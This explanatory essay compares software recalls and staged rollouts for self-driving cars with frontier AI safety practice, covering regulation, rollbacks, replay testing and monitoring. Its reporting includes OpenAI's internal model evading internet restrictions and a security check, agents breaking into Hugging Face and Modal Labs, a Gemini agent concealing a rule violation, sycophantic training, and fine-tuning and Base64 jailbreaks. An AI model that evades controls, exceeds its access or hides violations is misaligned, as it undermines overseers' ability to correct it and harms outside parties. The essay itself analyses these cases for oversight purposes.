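Waymo's school-bus recall shows even more clearly that a fix can be installed without working, because this fix didn't depend on owners choosing a setting. Waymo's robotaxis had been driving past school buses that were stopped with their red lights flashing. The company finished updating every affected car on 17 November 2025 and filed the recall three weeks later. But most of the incidents NHTSA's investigation identified happened after the update. In November 2026 the agency opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

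The update may still have helped. Waymo's fleet was growing quickly, so the number of incidents could rise while the rate per mile fell. But the update was supposed to keep the cars stopped until the bus let them pass, and some still drove on.

Ordinary car software has the same problem. Ford recalled some Maverick pickups because the rear-view camera image could freeze, and dealers updated the software. NHTSA has since received five complaints of frozen images in trucks that had the repair. Between 23 October and 19 November 2026, the agency opened ten investigations and petition reviews, three of which were recall queries.

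California's Department of Motor Vehicles can act against Waymo faster than NHTSA can, because the state requires driverless cars to have a permit from it. In November 2026 the department barred Waymo from state freeways, calling its robotaxis an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. It said three robotaxis had driven into closed construction zones and a fourth had tried to get past a police car that was slowing traffic. Waymo said the closed-lane problem had caused no collisions or injuries.

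Days later, Waymo filed two recalls that covered all 4,488 of its vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Waymo was still working on a repair for the closed-lane problem, so the freeway ban had ended the public's exposure before anyone knew how to fix the fault. NHTSA's usual process, by contrast, leaves the cars in use while engineers work on a repair.

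### Who can order a change to an AI model?

No US agency has a general power to recall an AI model. The European Commission comes closest to having that power. The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes a model has if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. They must test these models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, such as deaths or major disruption of critical infrastructure.

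The duties began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself. Under Article 93, it can request that a developer reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that ignores such a request can face a large fine. Before making a request, the Commission can open talks with the developer and make whatever the developer offers binding, which is similar to how NHTSA got its Autopilot recall.

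California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act rely on disclosure. Large developers must publish their safety procedures and report the worst incidents, and the state attorney general can seek penalties if they don't.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
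| Deadline for reporting incidents | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code of practice | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | The Commission's AI Office | California's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority for the 24-hour warning | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
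| Maximum penalty | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Can officials order a model changed or withdrawn? | Yes | No | No |

Under the EU's code of practice, developers have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for serious harm to someone's health. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025. Meta refused, so it has to show that it complies with the Act in some other way.

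The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the law closer to California's.

SB 53 defines reportable incidents narrowly. It covers theft of a model's parameters or loss of control over a model, but only if someone dies or is injured. It also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured or over $1 billion in damage. The only other reportable incident is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. An agent that breaks into another company's servers without hurting anyone may fit none of these. The Standing General Order has a similar gap for near misses,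 but it covers a crash in which an air bag deploys and no one is hurt.

Officials can sometimes use older laws to stop an AI model or have it destroyed. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. It restored the service about four weeks later, after adding an age check and giving people more control over the use of their data. In a 2021 settlement, the US Federal Trade Commission required the photo app Everalbum to delete facial recognition models it had built from users' photos without proper consent. But both cases were about privacy, and neither authority was checking whether a model was safe.

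### Lawsuits and promises

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was the foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). In a suit like this, a court may be able to issue an injunction requiring a company to change its conduct, which the officials who receive SB 53 reports cannot do. Florida has already asked for such an injunction.

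A lawsuit is a slow way to get a fix, though. The Benavides verdict came more than six years after the crash, and by then Tesla had replaced the software many times. An AI company replaces its models within months, so by the time a judge ordered a change to a particular model, it could easily be out of use. An order about how the company tests or monitors all its models would last longer, but the judge would have to decide what good testing is, and NHTSA has specialists to do that.

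The federal government has mostly relied on promises from AI companies. Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026 ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI). Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

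The auditors are therefore due a month before the standards. That may not matter much, since an auditor needs time to learn how a company works. The bigger weakness is that the commitments are voluntary. If an auditor finds that a safeguard has failed, nobody has the legal power under the Accord to make the company fix it. A company that publicly broke its promise might face another lawsuit, claiming that it had deceived the public.

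In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes binding rules that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside the leading companies. The government would be able to block risky training, and a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

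David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture" (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026), meaning that an industry has shaped its own regulation for its own benefit. The suspicion is reasonable, because Anthropic can afford evaluators and risk assessments more easily than a start-up can, and rules that all the leading companies can accept may protect them from new competitors. But the waiting period would most affect the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic. Lawmakers can also exempt smaller companies. SB 53 applies its strictest requirements only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

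Whether officials could use these powers well matters more than Amodei's motives. NHTSA acts on cars already on the road and can use crash reports to see what went wrong. An official deciding whether to block a training run would have to judge the danger of a model that did not yet exist, and so would be more likely to block a safe model or allow a dangerous one. Blocking a run is easier to justify when a repair after release would come too late or when nobody could carry one out.

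### Rolling back a model, and failing to

A developer that hosts its own model can carry out a repair faster than any carmaker. When OpenAI withdrew an update that made GPT-4o flatter users in April 2025, it could restore the earlier version from its own computers, without users installing anything. In one of the fastest recalls of its size, Tesla still had about 200,000 cars to update more than four months after filing.

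A rollback works only if the earlier version did not have the fault. If every version has had it, the developer has to restrict what the model can do, add a filter or withdraw the model. A rollback also removes the new version's improvements, which may include other safety repairs.

For an open-weight model, even withdrawal doesn't work. The developer can delete its own copy and ask hosting sites to delete theirs, and the European Commission could presumably order it to do both, but copies would remain on other people's computers. Carmakers can find most owners through vehicle registrations, but nobody keeps a register of people who have downloaded a model. The developer can publish a safer version, and responsible users may well switch to it, but people who want the dangerous behaviour will keep the old one.

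People who fine-tune a model can also remove its developer's safeguards. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than 20 cents, after which it followed almost any harmful instruction. They used OpenAI's own service, where the company can screen the training data or close the account. No one can do either with an open-weight model. Independent engineers can repair an open-weight model without waiting for its developer, but they can't make anyone else use the repaired copy. So the decision to publish the parameters has to be right the first time, and a regulator that can act only after release has very little power over it.

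Retraining a model raises the same question that NHTSA asked about Autopilot, which is whether the fix works. A developer usually corrects bad behaviour by training the model on examples of what it should have done. The model then behaves well on those examples and may also behave well on similar ones. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, found that leading models of the time refused harmful requests in plain English but could be made to answer the same requests written in Base64, a code that turns text into a string of letters and digits. They argued that the models had learned to read many kinds of input that their safety training had not covered. Developers have since blocked many such tricks, but they still can't test every way of making a request.

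A developer should therefore test a correction on cases it did not train on. Suppose it retrains a model on 1,000 prompts that used to produce dangerous answers, and the model now answers them all safely. This is weak evidence that the correction works, because the model may have learned little beyond those prompts. If the model also answers 300 new prompts of the same kind without a failure, the rule of three puts its failure rate on such prompts below about 1 percent. That result doesn't cover requests in another language or long conversations that approach the subject gradually.

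An outside tester is more likely to think of such cases, as NHTSA's staff did when they covered the camera. Of the three AI laws, only the EU's lets officials run such a test themselves.

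## Can developers learn from real use without exposing the public?

Developers can learn a good deal from real use while exposing few people or none. They can run new software on real inputs without letting it act, or give it to a small group before everyone else. Carmakers have used both methods for years, and AI companies now use their own versions of them.

### Shadow mode in Tesla's cars

Shadow mode is Tesla's term for running driving software in a customer's car without giving it control. In its usual form it has five steps:

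1. The new software receives live camera images while a person drives.
2. It works out how it would steer, accelerate or brake.
3. The car records these choices but does not carry them out.
4. The car compares them with what the driver did and flags large differences.
5. It sends video and other data from those moments to Tesla, where engineers decide who was right and use the clips to improve the software.

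Engineers have to make that judgement because the driver may have been the one at fault. If the driver and the software both miss a pedestrian, the car flags nothing because there is no disagreement between them.

In 2016, Tesla described an early use of shadow mode, when it wanted Autopilot to brake based on radar alone. Bridges and overhead signs can easily look like obstacles on radar. According to Tech Insider's *Upgrading Autopilot*, a copy of Tesla's announcement, the cars would at first only compare when they would have braked with what their drivers did. If several cars drove safely past an object, Tesla would add it to a list of things to ignore. Fortune (2016) reported that the cars would not brake for radar signals until, in Tesla's words, "the data shows that false braking events would be rare". Shadow mode suited this task because braking is a single decision, and a driver who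 passes safely under a bridge has shown that braking was unnecessary.

In 2016, Teslarati, a news site that covers Tesla, described shadow mode as a way to gather enough data to convince regulators that a fully self-driving car was safe. In a letter to California's Department of Motor Vehicles, quoted by Automotive Testing Technology International in 2018, Tesla said it had hundreds of thousands of customers' cars testing autonomous technology in shadow mode and could draw on "billions of miles" of driving data. It also reported that it had tested no cars in autonomous mode on California's public roads in 2017. It is unclear from the wording how many of those miles were driven with new software running in the background.

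The best-documented use of shadow mode came in 2021, when Tesla was preparing to drop radar. Andrej Karpathy, then its head of AI, said in a talk that the training data for the new camera-only system had gone through the shadow-mode loop seven times. According to the newsletter Dynamically Typed, this produced a million ten-second videos containing six billion labelled objects. Karpathy's team had written 221 triggers that made cars save a clip, and many had nothing to do with the driver, such as one that detected disagreements between radar and cameras. The car site 42how says most people have an incomplete idea of shadow mode. Much of it seems to have been a way of collecting useful training examples, which is valuable but is not the same as testing whether a system is safe.

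Phantom braking complaints rose within months of the switch to cameras, and the switch plausibly caused the rise. Tesla either missed the problem in the seven rounds or saw it and judged it acceptable. Outsiders can't tell which, because Tesla does not seem to have published how often its shadow software disagreed with drivers or how well those disagreements predicted later failures.

### Errors that build up, and drivers who relax

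Software in shadow mode never has to respond to the results of its own actions. Suppose it would steer one degree too far to the left. The driver steers correctly, so the next camera image still comes from the middle of the lane. If the software were driving and did not correct the error, the car would move 87 centimetres sideways over the next 50 metres, almost to the edge of a typical lane. Recordings of good driving rarely include that position, so the software may well make a worse mistake there.

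*LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found that judging a model's plans only from positions a human driver had reached, as shadow mode does, can hide failures at something as basic as a 90-degree turn. The researchers tested six leading research models that learn to drive largely from recordings of people. Four had scores on a standard test that judges plans this way, and their plans for turns succeeded 86 to 95 percent of the time. When all six had to drive the turns themselves in realistic simulations, they passed only 36 percent on average, even though the researchers judged them more leniently. The most common failure was leaving the road or hitting something beside it, which ended 38 to 48 percent of the failed turns, depending on the simulator. Only about a tenth ended in a collision with another vehicle.

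Very small errors in direction could make a turn fail. Rotating the car by four degrees as it entered a junction made three of the models fail between a fifth and a third of the turns they had otherwise passed. Moving it five centimetres sideways had almost no effect. When the researchers corrected the direction of the models' plans, typically by less than two degrees, about half of the failed turns succeeded.

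These were research models in simulators, and Tesla's customers can see that FSD usually manages a turn. But the experiment shows that a model can agree closely with human drivers and still be unable to drive. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) introduced an earlier benchmark, *nuPlan*, and found a similar result. Models trained on human driving did best on recordings, but simple hand-written rules did best once the car's own actions changed the scene. The rules may have had an unfair advantage, because the simulated traffic followed similar rules.

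Developers can let the software drive in simulation and train it on the situations it gets itself into, which reveals many of these errors without putting anyone at risk. Gao and colleagues did this with an open-source lane-keeping model. Training on recorded driving raised its pass rate in one simulator from 19 to 51 percent, and training on its own simulated drives raised it to 76 percent. *DriveMLP* (2026) reports that a simple model trained this way coped much better with disturbances than leading models trained only on recordings.

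Shadow mode also misses how people behave once they trust the software, and simulation helps less with this. While new software runs in the background, the driver is still driving and has every reason to watch the road. NHTSA found Autopilot defective because its design let drivers stop paying attention. Billions of miles in shadow mode could not have revealed this, because drivers relax only after the software has steered well for them.

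Shadow mode also becomes a weaker test of the software as owners trust FSD more. TechSpot reports that Tesla owners increasingly hand routine driving to FSD, even on crowded city streets. That leaves less human driving to compare new software with, and the remaining driving may be unusual, such as trips where owners trust FSD least.

### Starting with a small group

To learn how people use a system, a developer has to let some of them use it. Tesla gave FSD Beta, its first version for city streets, to a small group of customers in October 2020. A year later it began admitting other owners based on a safety score out of 100, which reflected behavior such as hard braking, sharp turns and following too closely. Drivers with perfect scores got the software first, and Tesla gradually lowered the requirement. In November 2022 it dropped the score requirement and offered the software to everyone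 in North America who had paid for it.

One bad update shows the benefit of this approach. In October 2021 Tesla released version 10.3, which gave false collision warnings and sometimes braked for no reason. Drivers complained at once, and Tesla began withdrawing the update within a day. The recall that followed covered 11,704 cars, a small part of Tesla's fleet.

The small group helped much less with a fault that Tesla had built in deliberately. From the start, FSD Beta could roll slowly through some stop signs. Tesla removed the feature only in early 2022, after NHTSA objected, and by then nearly 54,000 cars had it. A staged rollout gives a developer time to react to surprises, but it won't fix behaviour that the developer considers acceptable.

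The rule of three gives a rough idea of how large the first group must be. If a fault occurs once in N miles, the group has to drive about 3N miles to have a 95 percent chance of meeting it at least once. Suppose each driver covers 30 miles a day:

| Fault occurs once in | Miles needed | Time with 1,000 drivers | Time with 100,000 drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 miles | 30,000 | 1 day | 15 minutes |
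| 1 million miles | 3 million | 100 days | 1 day |
| 100 million miles | 300 million | 27 years | 100 days |

A thousand drivers will quickly find a common fault but will almost certainly miss one that kills someone every 100 million miles. The table also assumes that someone notices the fault every time. If drivers notice and report it only one time in ten, the group needs ten times as many miles.

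A smaller group reduces the number of failures that happen after the developer discovers a fault, but not the number that happen before the developer has a good chance of seeing one. The expected number before that point is three in every row of the table. If a fault occurs once in a million miles and engineers take 30 days to understand it and withdraw the update, a group of 1,000 will have about one more failure in that time, while a group of 100,000 will have 90.

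Choosing careful drivers can also make the software look safer than it would be with ordinary drivers. Suppose the software makes an error every 10,000 miles that will cause a crash unless the driver corrects it. If careful drivers correct 95% of these errors and ordinary drivers correct 80%, the careful group will crash once every 200,000 miles and the ordinary group once every 50,000. A wide release would then quadruple the crash rate without any change to the software. Careful drivers are still a sensible first group because they protect the people around them, who never agreed to take part. But the developer should judge the software by how often drivers have to correct it, as well as by how often they crash.

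Waymo had to make a bigger change, from cars with trained safety drivers to cars with nobody at the wheel. The project began at Google in 2009. In 2017 Waymo started sending empty cars around a suburb of Phoenix, and in October 2020 it opened driverless rides there to the public. It repeated the sequence in later cities, often carrying its own employees before other passengers.

Good safety drivers, like careful customers, hide a car's failures by taking over before they cause a crash. To allow for this, Waymo simulated what would have happened if its safety drivers had not taken over. In a 2020 report on about 6.1 million miles of driving around Phoenix, it counted 47 collisions and minor contacts, 29 of which happened only in simulation. Counting only the 18 real ones would have made the cars look more than twice as safe.

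A safety driver can also fail to prevent a crash. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was looking at a phone. Even Waymo's careful steps did not reveal every problem. Its trouble with school buses emerged years after the public began riding in its driverless cars.

### Replaying old conversations through a new model

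AI companies can do something very close to shadow mode. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company takes recent ChatGPT conversations, strips out identifying details and deletes the old model's last reply. A new model then writes a replacement, which no user sees. Software checks these replies for known kinds of bad behaviour, such as lying about the use of tools, and looks for new kinds. If the company releases the model, it can compare its forecast of the model's behaviour with what happens.

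In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested whether replaying conversations could predict how a model would behave after release, using about 1.3 million conversations from four versions of GPT-5. They looked at 13 cases in which the rate of a kind of forbidden content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 after a release. Replaying conversations predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, compared with 7 for the difficult prompts OpenAI normally uses.

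The forecasts of exact rates were less impressive. For GPT-5.4, they were no more accurate overall than assuming that every kind of bad behaviour would stay as common as before. That assumption was hard to beat because many of the rates had barely changed. The replays did better on most of the rates that did change noticeably. The worst error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2. They blame differences between their test setup and the real product, which they say they have since addressed.

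Models can often tell when they are being tested and may behave better as a result. Replays have a clear advantage over artificial tests because they are harder to recognize as tests. GPT-5.2 classified 5.4 percent of real conversations and 5.1 percent of replayed ones as tests, but nearly all of the traditional tests. Driver-assistance systems have no comparable ability to recognize a test and change their behavior.

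The method otherwise has much the same limits as shadow mode. The old model wrote all the earlier replies, so replays don't test how the new one continues a conversation after its own earlier mistakes. Simulating several replies did not noticeably improve the estimates in early experiments, so this gap may matter little for the behaviours OpenAI tracks. It probably matters more for harms that develop over weeks, such as a model slowly encouraging a delusion. Replays also can't show what people will ask a more capable model to do, or how much they will come to trust it. OpenAI says it can't expect to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. At a billion messages a day, a failure slightly rarer than that would happen almost 5,000 times.

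Agents are harder to replay because their actions change things outside the conversation. Running an unreleased agent on live systems could cause the harm the developer is trying to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had a second model imitate those systems' responses, using copies of the original code and records of past responses. Another model then did no better than chance at telling the real sessions from the simulated ones. This is encouraging, but the sessions came from OpenAI employees, whose work may be quite unlike that of other users.

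Outsiders can use a weaker version of the method. When Williams and colleagues replayed public conversations from WildChat, their estimates were typically wrong by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 when they used OpenAI's private data. Using WildChat, they correctly identified the better of two models 64 percent of the time. That is too unreliable for deciding whether a model is safe to release, but it gives researchers a rough check on a developer's claims.

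### OpenAI's long-running model

A developer can go further and let its own staff use a model before anyone else does. The best-documented success of this kind is one OpenAI described in July 2026, involving a model that could work by itself for very long periods. The model had already disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. After its usual tests, OpenAI gave the model to a limited number of employees and monitored what it did.

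The model soon did things those tests had not caught. In one exercise, it had to find a faster way to train a small language model, which is also the task in a public competition. It was told to share its results only on OpenAI's internal messaging system, but the competition's rules required entrants to post theirs on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model followed the competition's rules. It spent about an hour getting past the restrictions meant to keep it off the internet, then posted its work.

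In another task, the model tried to obtain private solutions that other AI systems had submitted. An automated security check stopped it, but the model found a way around it. The model explained what it was doing both to the user and in its written reasoning. OpenAI's safeguards mostly judged one action at a time, and each step could look acceptable even when the whole sequence was not.

OpenAI paused access and turned the incidents into new tests. It found that models that did better on these tests also behaved better in real use. The model had been worse at remembering its instructions during long tasks than during short ones, and OpenAI trained it to improve. OpenAI also built a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can stop the model and alert the user.

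To check the repair, OpenAI replayed a small set of the tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged everything they missed to be of low severity. One missed command would have shut down every program the model had permission to stop on the machine it was using, but it timed out. OpenAI then restored limited access, and several weeks later the company had seen no serious attempt to get round the safeguards.

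OpenAI completed the whole learning loop, from noticing a failure to checking the fix, before the public had the model. Tesla had not completed it for glare after more than two and a half years. But OpenAI doesn't say how many incidents occurred or what share the new monitor caught, and nobody outside the company seems to have checked the result. OpenAI also acknowledges that the replay was an imperfect test, because the model may act differently the second time.

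Outsiders were partly exposed too. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub post, but other competitors had already seen it, and six later record-breaking entries cited it. One of those entries came from a model made by Anthropic, a rival, that had read the post during a test and built on it. This was harmless, and arguably useful, because the post contained a good idea. If it had contained a password or dangerous code, OpenAI would have closed it too late.

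OpenAI had a much more serious incident the same month, when its agents broke into Hugging Face. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that they also broke into Modal Labs, another technology company, while trying to score higher on an internal cybersecurity test. Keeping a model inside the company protects the public only if the model can't reach outside systems.

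Developers also learn little about deliberate misuse from internal use. Employees may discover that an agent ignores its instructions, but they are unlikely to try to commit fraud with it. Like Tesla's high-scoring drivers, they are also better than most people at noticing problems.

### Anthropic's restricted and paused releases

Developers can widen access to a model a little by giving it to selected partners. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Claude Mythos Preview model from the public and offered it to nearly 50 organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, through Project Glasswing. It later invited about 150 more, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. The model was exceptionally good at finding security flaws in software, and the partners were to use it to find and fix flaws in their own software.

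In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026) accepted Anthropic's argument that the software industry needed time to prepare. Claude Mythos had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The main purpose of restricting it was therefore to let defenders act before attackers had similar tools, as Altman recommends. Anthropic could also learn how the model behaved when experts used it, but watching large companies repair their own software would teach it very little about what criminals might try.

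In September, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 to everyone and Claude Mythos 5.1 only to vetted organisations. According to *How to Use Claude Mythos*, a third-party guide from mythos.one, the two are the same model, but Fable refuses risky requests about cybersecurity and biology or passes them to a less capable model. This lets the company learn from the public's ordinary use while limiting the most dangerous abilities to a smaller group, but only as long as the public can't get past Fable's safeguards.

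A company that hosts its model can also release it to a small percentage of users and add more each day. Users have so many conversations that even a release to 1 percent of them will reveal a fairly rare failure within hours. But the company still has to measure the right thing. OpenAI tested its flattering GPT-4o update on a small number of users before releasing it widely in April 2025, and the results looked good because those users liked it.

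On 30 November 2026 Amodei said Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes him explaining that the company's misuse classifiers, which screen conversations for dangerous requests, "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. Anthropic had also limited its own employees' use of one model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) reports that the company had already stopped some training for several weeks that summer after its models took unauthorised actions.

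*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei announced two further delays. Anthropic put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, and it will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on making models more capable. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the six-week delay.

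OpenAI paused its long-running model because of what the model had done, but Anthropic paused its releases because a safeguard had fallen short before the public could test it. Anthropic's approach exposes fewer people, but the company has to know in advance how good a safeguard must be. It also decides for itself when its classifiers have met that standard. Anthropic has given outside evaluators, including METR, access to its models similar to what its employees have. The evaluators may therefore be able to tell whether the decision is sound, but they can't make the company wait.

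Anthropic could test improved classifiers in something like shadow mode, by running them on conversations with its current models and recording what they would have blocked. This would give Anthropic a good estimate of how often the classifiers would interfere with legitimate work. It would be less useful for estimating how well they would stop attackers, because attackers have no reason to change their methods until the classifiers start blocking them.

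## Which frontier AI failures show up in use, and which stay hidden?

Some AI failures annoy people so much that the developer hears about them within a day. Others seem helpful to the person they harm, or leave no sign in an ordinary conversation. The table sorts failures by who would notice them.

| Who would notice | Example | Would more use reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users, quickly | An update that made GPT-4o flatter people | Yes, within days |
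| Possibly nobody in the conversation | A chatbot that reinforces a delusion | Only if the developer looks for it |
| A monitor that checks an agent's work | An agent that breaks a rule and leaves this out of its answer | Yes, if the monitor can recognise it |
| Nobody, in ordinary use | A model that takes shortcuts without mentioning them | Mostly not |
| Researchers who compare large groups of people | Gradual loss of a skill | No, and it may make the harm harder to measure |

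### Flattery that users noticed

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o. By Sunday the company could see that the model had become sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday, OpenAI limited the damage by changing the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

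The fault came from training. OpenAI has a model write answers, scores them with several reward signals, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early view was that this signal and several other changes had each looked helpful alone, but together they weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

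OpenAI had tested the update before release, but none of the tests it required for a launch measured sycophancy. Results on the standard tests generally looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new version. The trial was unlikely to catch the fault because it largely measured whether users approved of the model's answers, and the new signal had trained the model to win their approval. The only warning came from some of OpenAI's expert testers, who said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the good results than to their impressions and released the update.

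OpenAI then promised that problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality would now block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' judgement. The company also said it would add sycophancy tests, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. Willison (2025), who had found OpenAI's first explanation thin, compared its longer follow-up to a good report on a service outage.

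This is about as well as learning from deployment can go, but it depended on people noticing a sudden change in a model they knew. If GPT-4o had always flattered them a little, they would have had nothing to compare it with, and some would have liked it. If the plaintiffs in the California lawsuits are right about GPT-4o's launch version, the rollback returned users to a milder form of the same fault. More use would not necessarily have exposed it, because users who are satisfied with flattering answers give them a thumbs-up.

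### Harm that the user may not report

Someone whose delusion a chatbot has reinforced is unlikely to complain that it agreed with them. A person who has come to depend on a chatbot may rate it very highly. The developer has to go looking for these failures, and OpenAI published its first broad estimates in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), together with the results of an update to GPT-5:

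| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance on ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users showing possible signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Messages showing possible signs | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Estimated fall in poor responses in real use | 65% | 65% | 80% |
| Good responses in OpenAI's automated test, before and after | 27%, then 92% | 77%, then 91% | 50%, then 97% |
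| Fall in poor responses compared with GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |

City AM's *ChatGPT* converts the 0.07 percent into roughly 560,000 people a week. With the same user count, 0.15 percent would be 1.2 million. These people showed signs of trouble, but the figures don't measure how many of them ChatGPT harmed, helped or left unaffected.

The shares are also uncertain because they are so small. If OpenAI's software wrongly flagged one user in 5,000, false alarms would make up more than a quarter of the 0.07 percent. Cases the software missed would raise the true figure. OpenAI says its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

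The last two rows of the table show very different improvements. In the automated test for psychosis and mania, poor responses fell from 73 to 8 percent, a drop of 89 percent, but clinicians found a drop of only 39 percent, the smallest of the three they measured. Part of the gap may come from different baselines, since the automated test compared the update with an earlier GPT-5 and the clinicians compared it with GPT-4o. But OpenAI also uses the same written definitions of a good response to train the model and to track its performance, so the model may have learned to satisfy the test more than to meet a patient's needs. The clinicians' result probably deserves more weight, even though they agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

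OpenAI has since worked on addressing danger that becomes clear only over time. It says the signs can be subtle and spread across many messages, and it has tested "safety summaries" meant to help ChatGPT recognise them. This work covers self-harm and harm to others, but not ordinary dependence or delusions that don't threaten anyone's life. OpenAI has also developed tests that simulate long conversations about mental health. Separately, a California court has combined a number of the lawsuits into one proceeding.

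In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said people had begun using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this had not been a main focus of its safety work. The company learned of this change through deployment and would have struggled to learn of it in a laboratory. But counting more conversations can't show whether the chatbot left those people better or worse off.

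### Agents whose answers leave things out

When an agent finishes a long task, the user normally sees the result and few of the steps. *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* describes an agent, built from an official tutorial, that received an unexpected response from one of its tools. The model identified an explicit rule and a way to obey it in its written reasoning, but then broke the rule. Its answer concealed the violation, so a user who read only that answer would have had no reason to complain.

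One example is little evidence of how often this happens. OpenAI has better evidence from software it built to monitor its staff's coding agents. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that the monitor reviewed tens of millions of agent runs over five months. It raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many of them caused by staff deliberately testing it. No real run reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour such as coherent scheming.

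If "tens of millions" means at least 20 million, moderate alerts came up in at most one run in 20,000. By the rule of three, the rate of top-level incidents was probably below one in 6 million, provided the monitor would have recognised one. According to OpenAI, the monitor flagged every incident that employees reported separately, as well as others they had not reported. This suggests that it rarely misses what people notice. It is weaker evidence about well-concealed misbehaviour, because the monitor may miss the same things employees do.

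A monitor's record also covers only the work it watches. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a cybersecurity test, which is quite different from helping staff write code. OpenAI's monitor reviewed runs after they had finished, so it could help the company learn from harm but not prevent it.

Even so, these failures suit the learning loop fairly well. More use produces more incidents, and the developer can turn each one into a test, as OpenAI did with its long-running model. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts, can be far more effective than monitoring its actions and outputs alone. That advantage lasts only as long as the written reasoning reflects what the model is doing.

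### Faults that leave no sign

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reports that a model's written reasoning became less informative during a small training run that was not part of any product. A penalty for taking shortcuts, which means satisfying whatever grades the task without doing the task properly, accidentally applied to the model's reasoning as well. Cheng (2026) quotes the main passage in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

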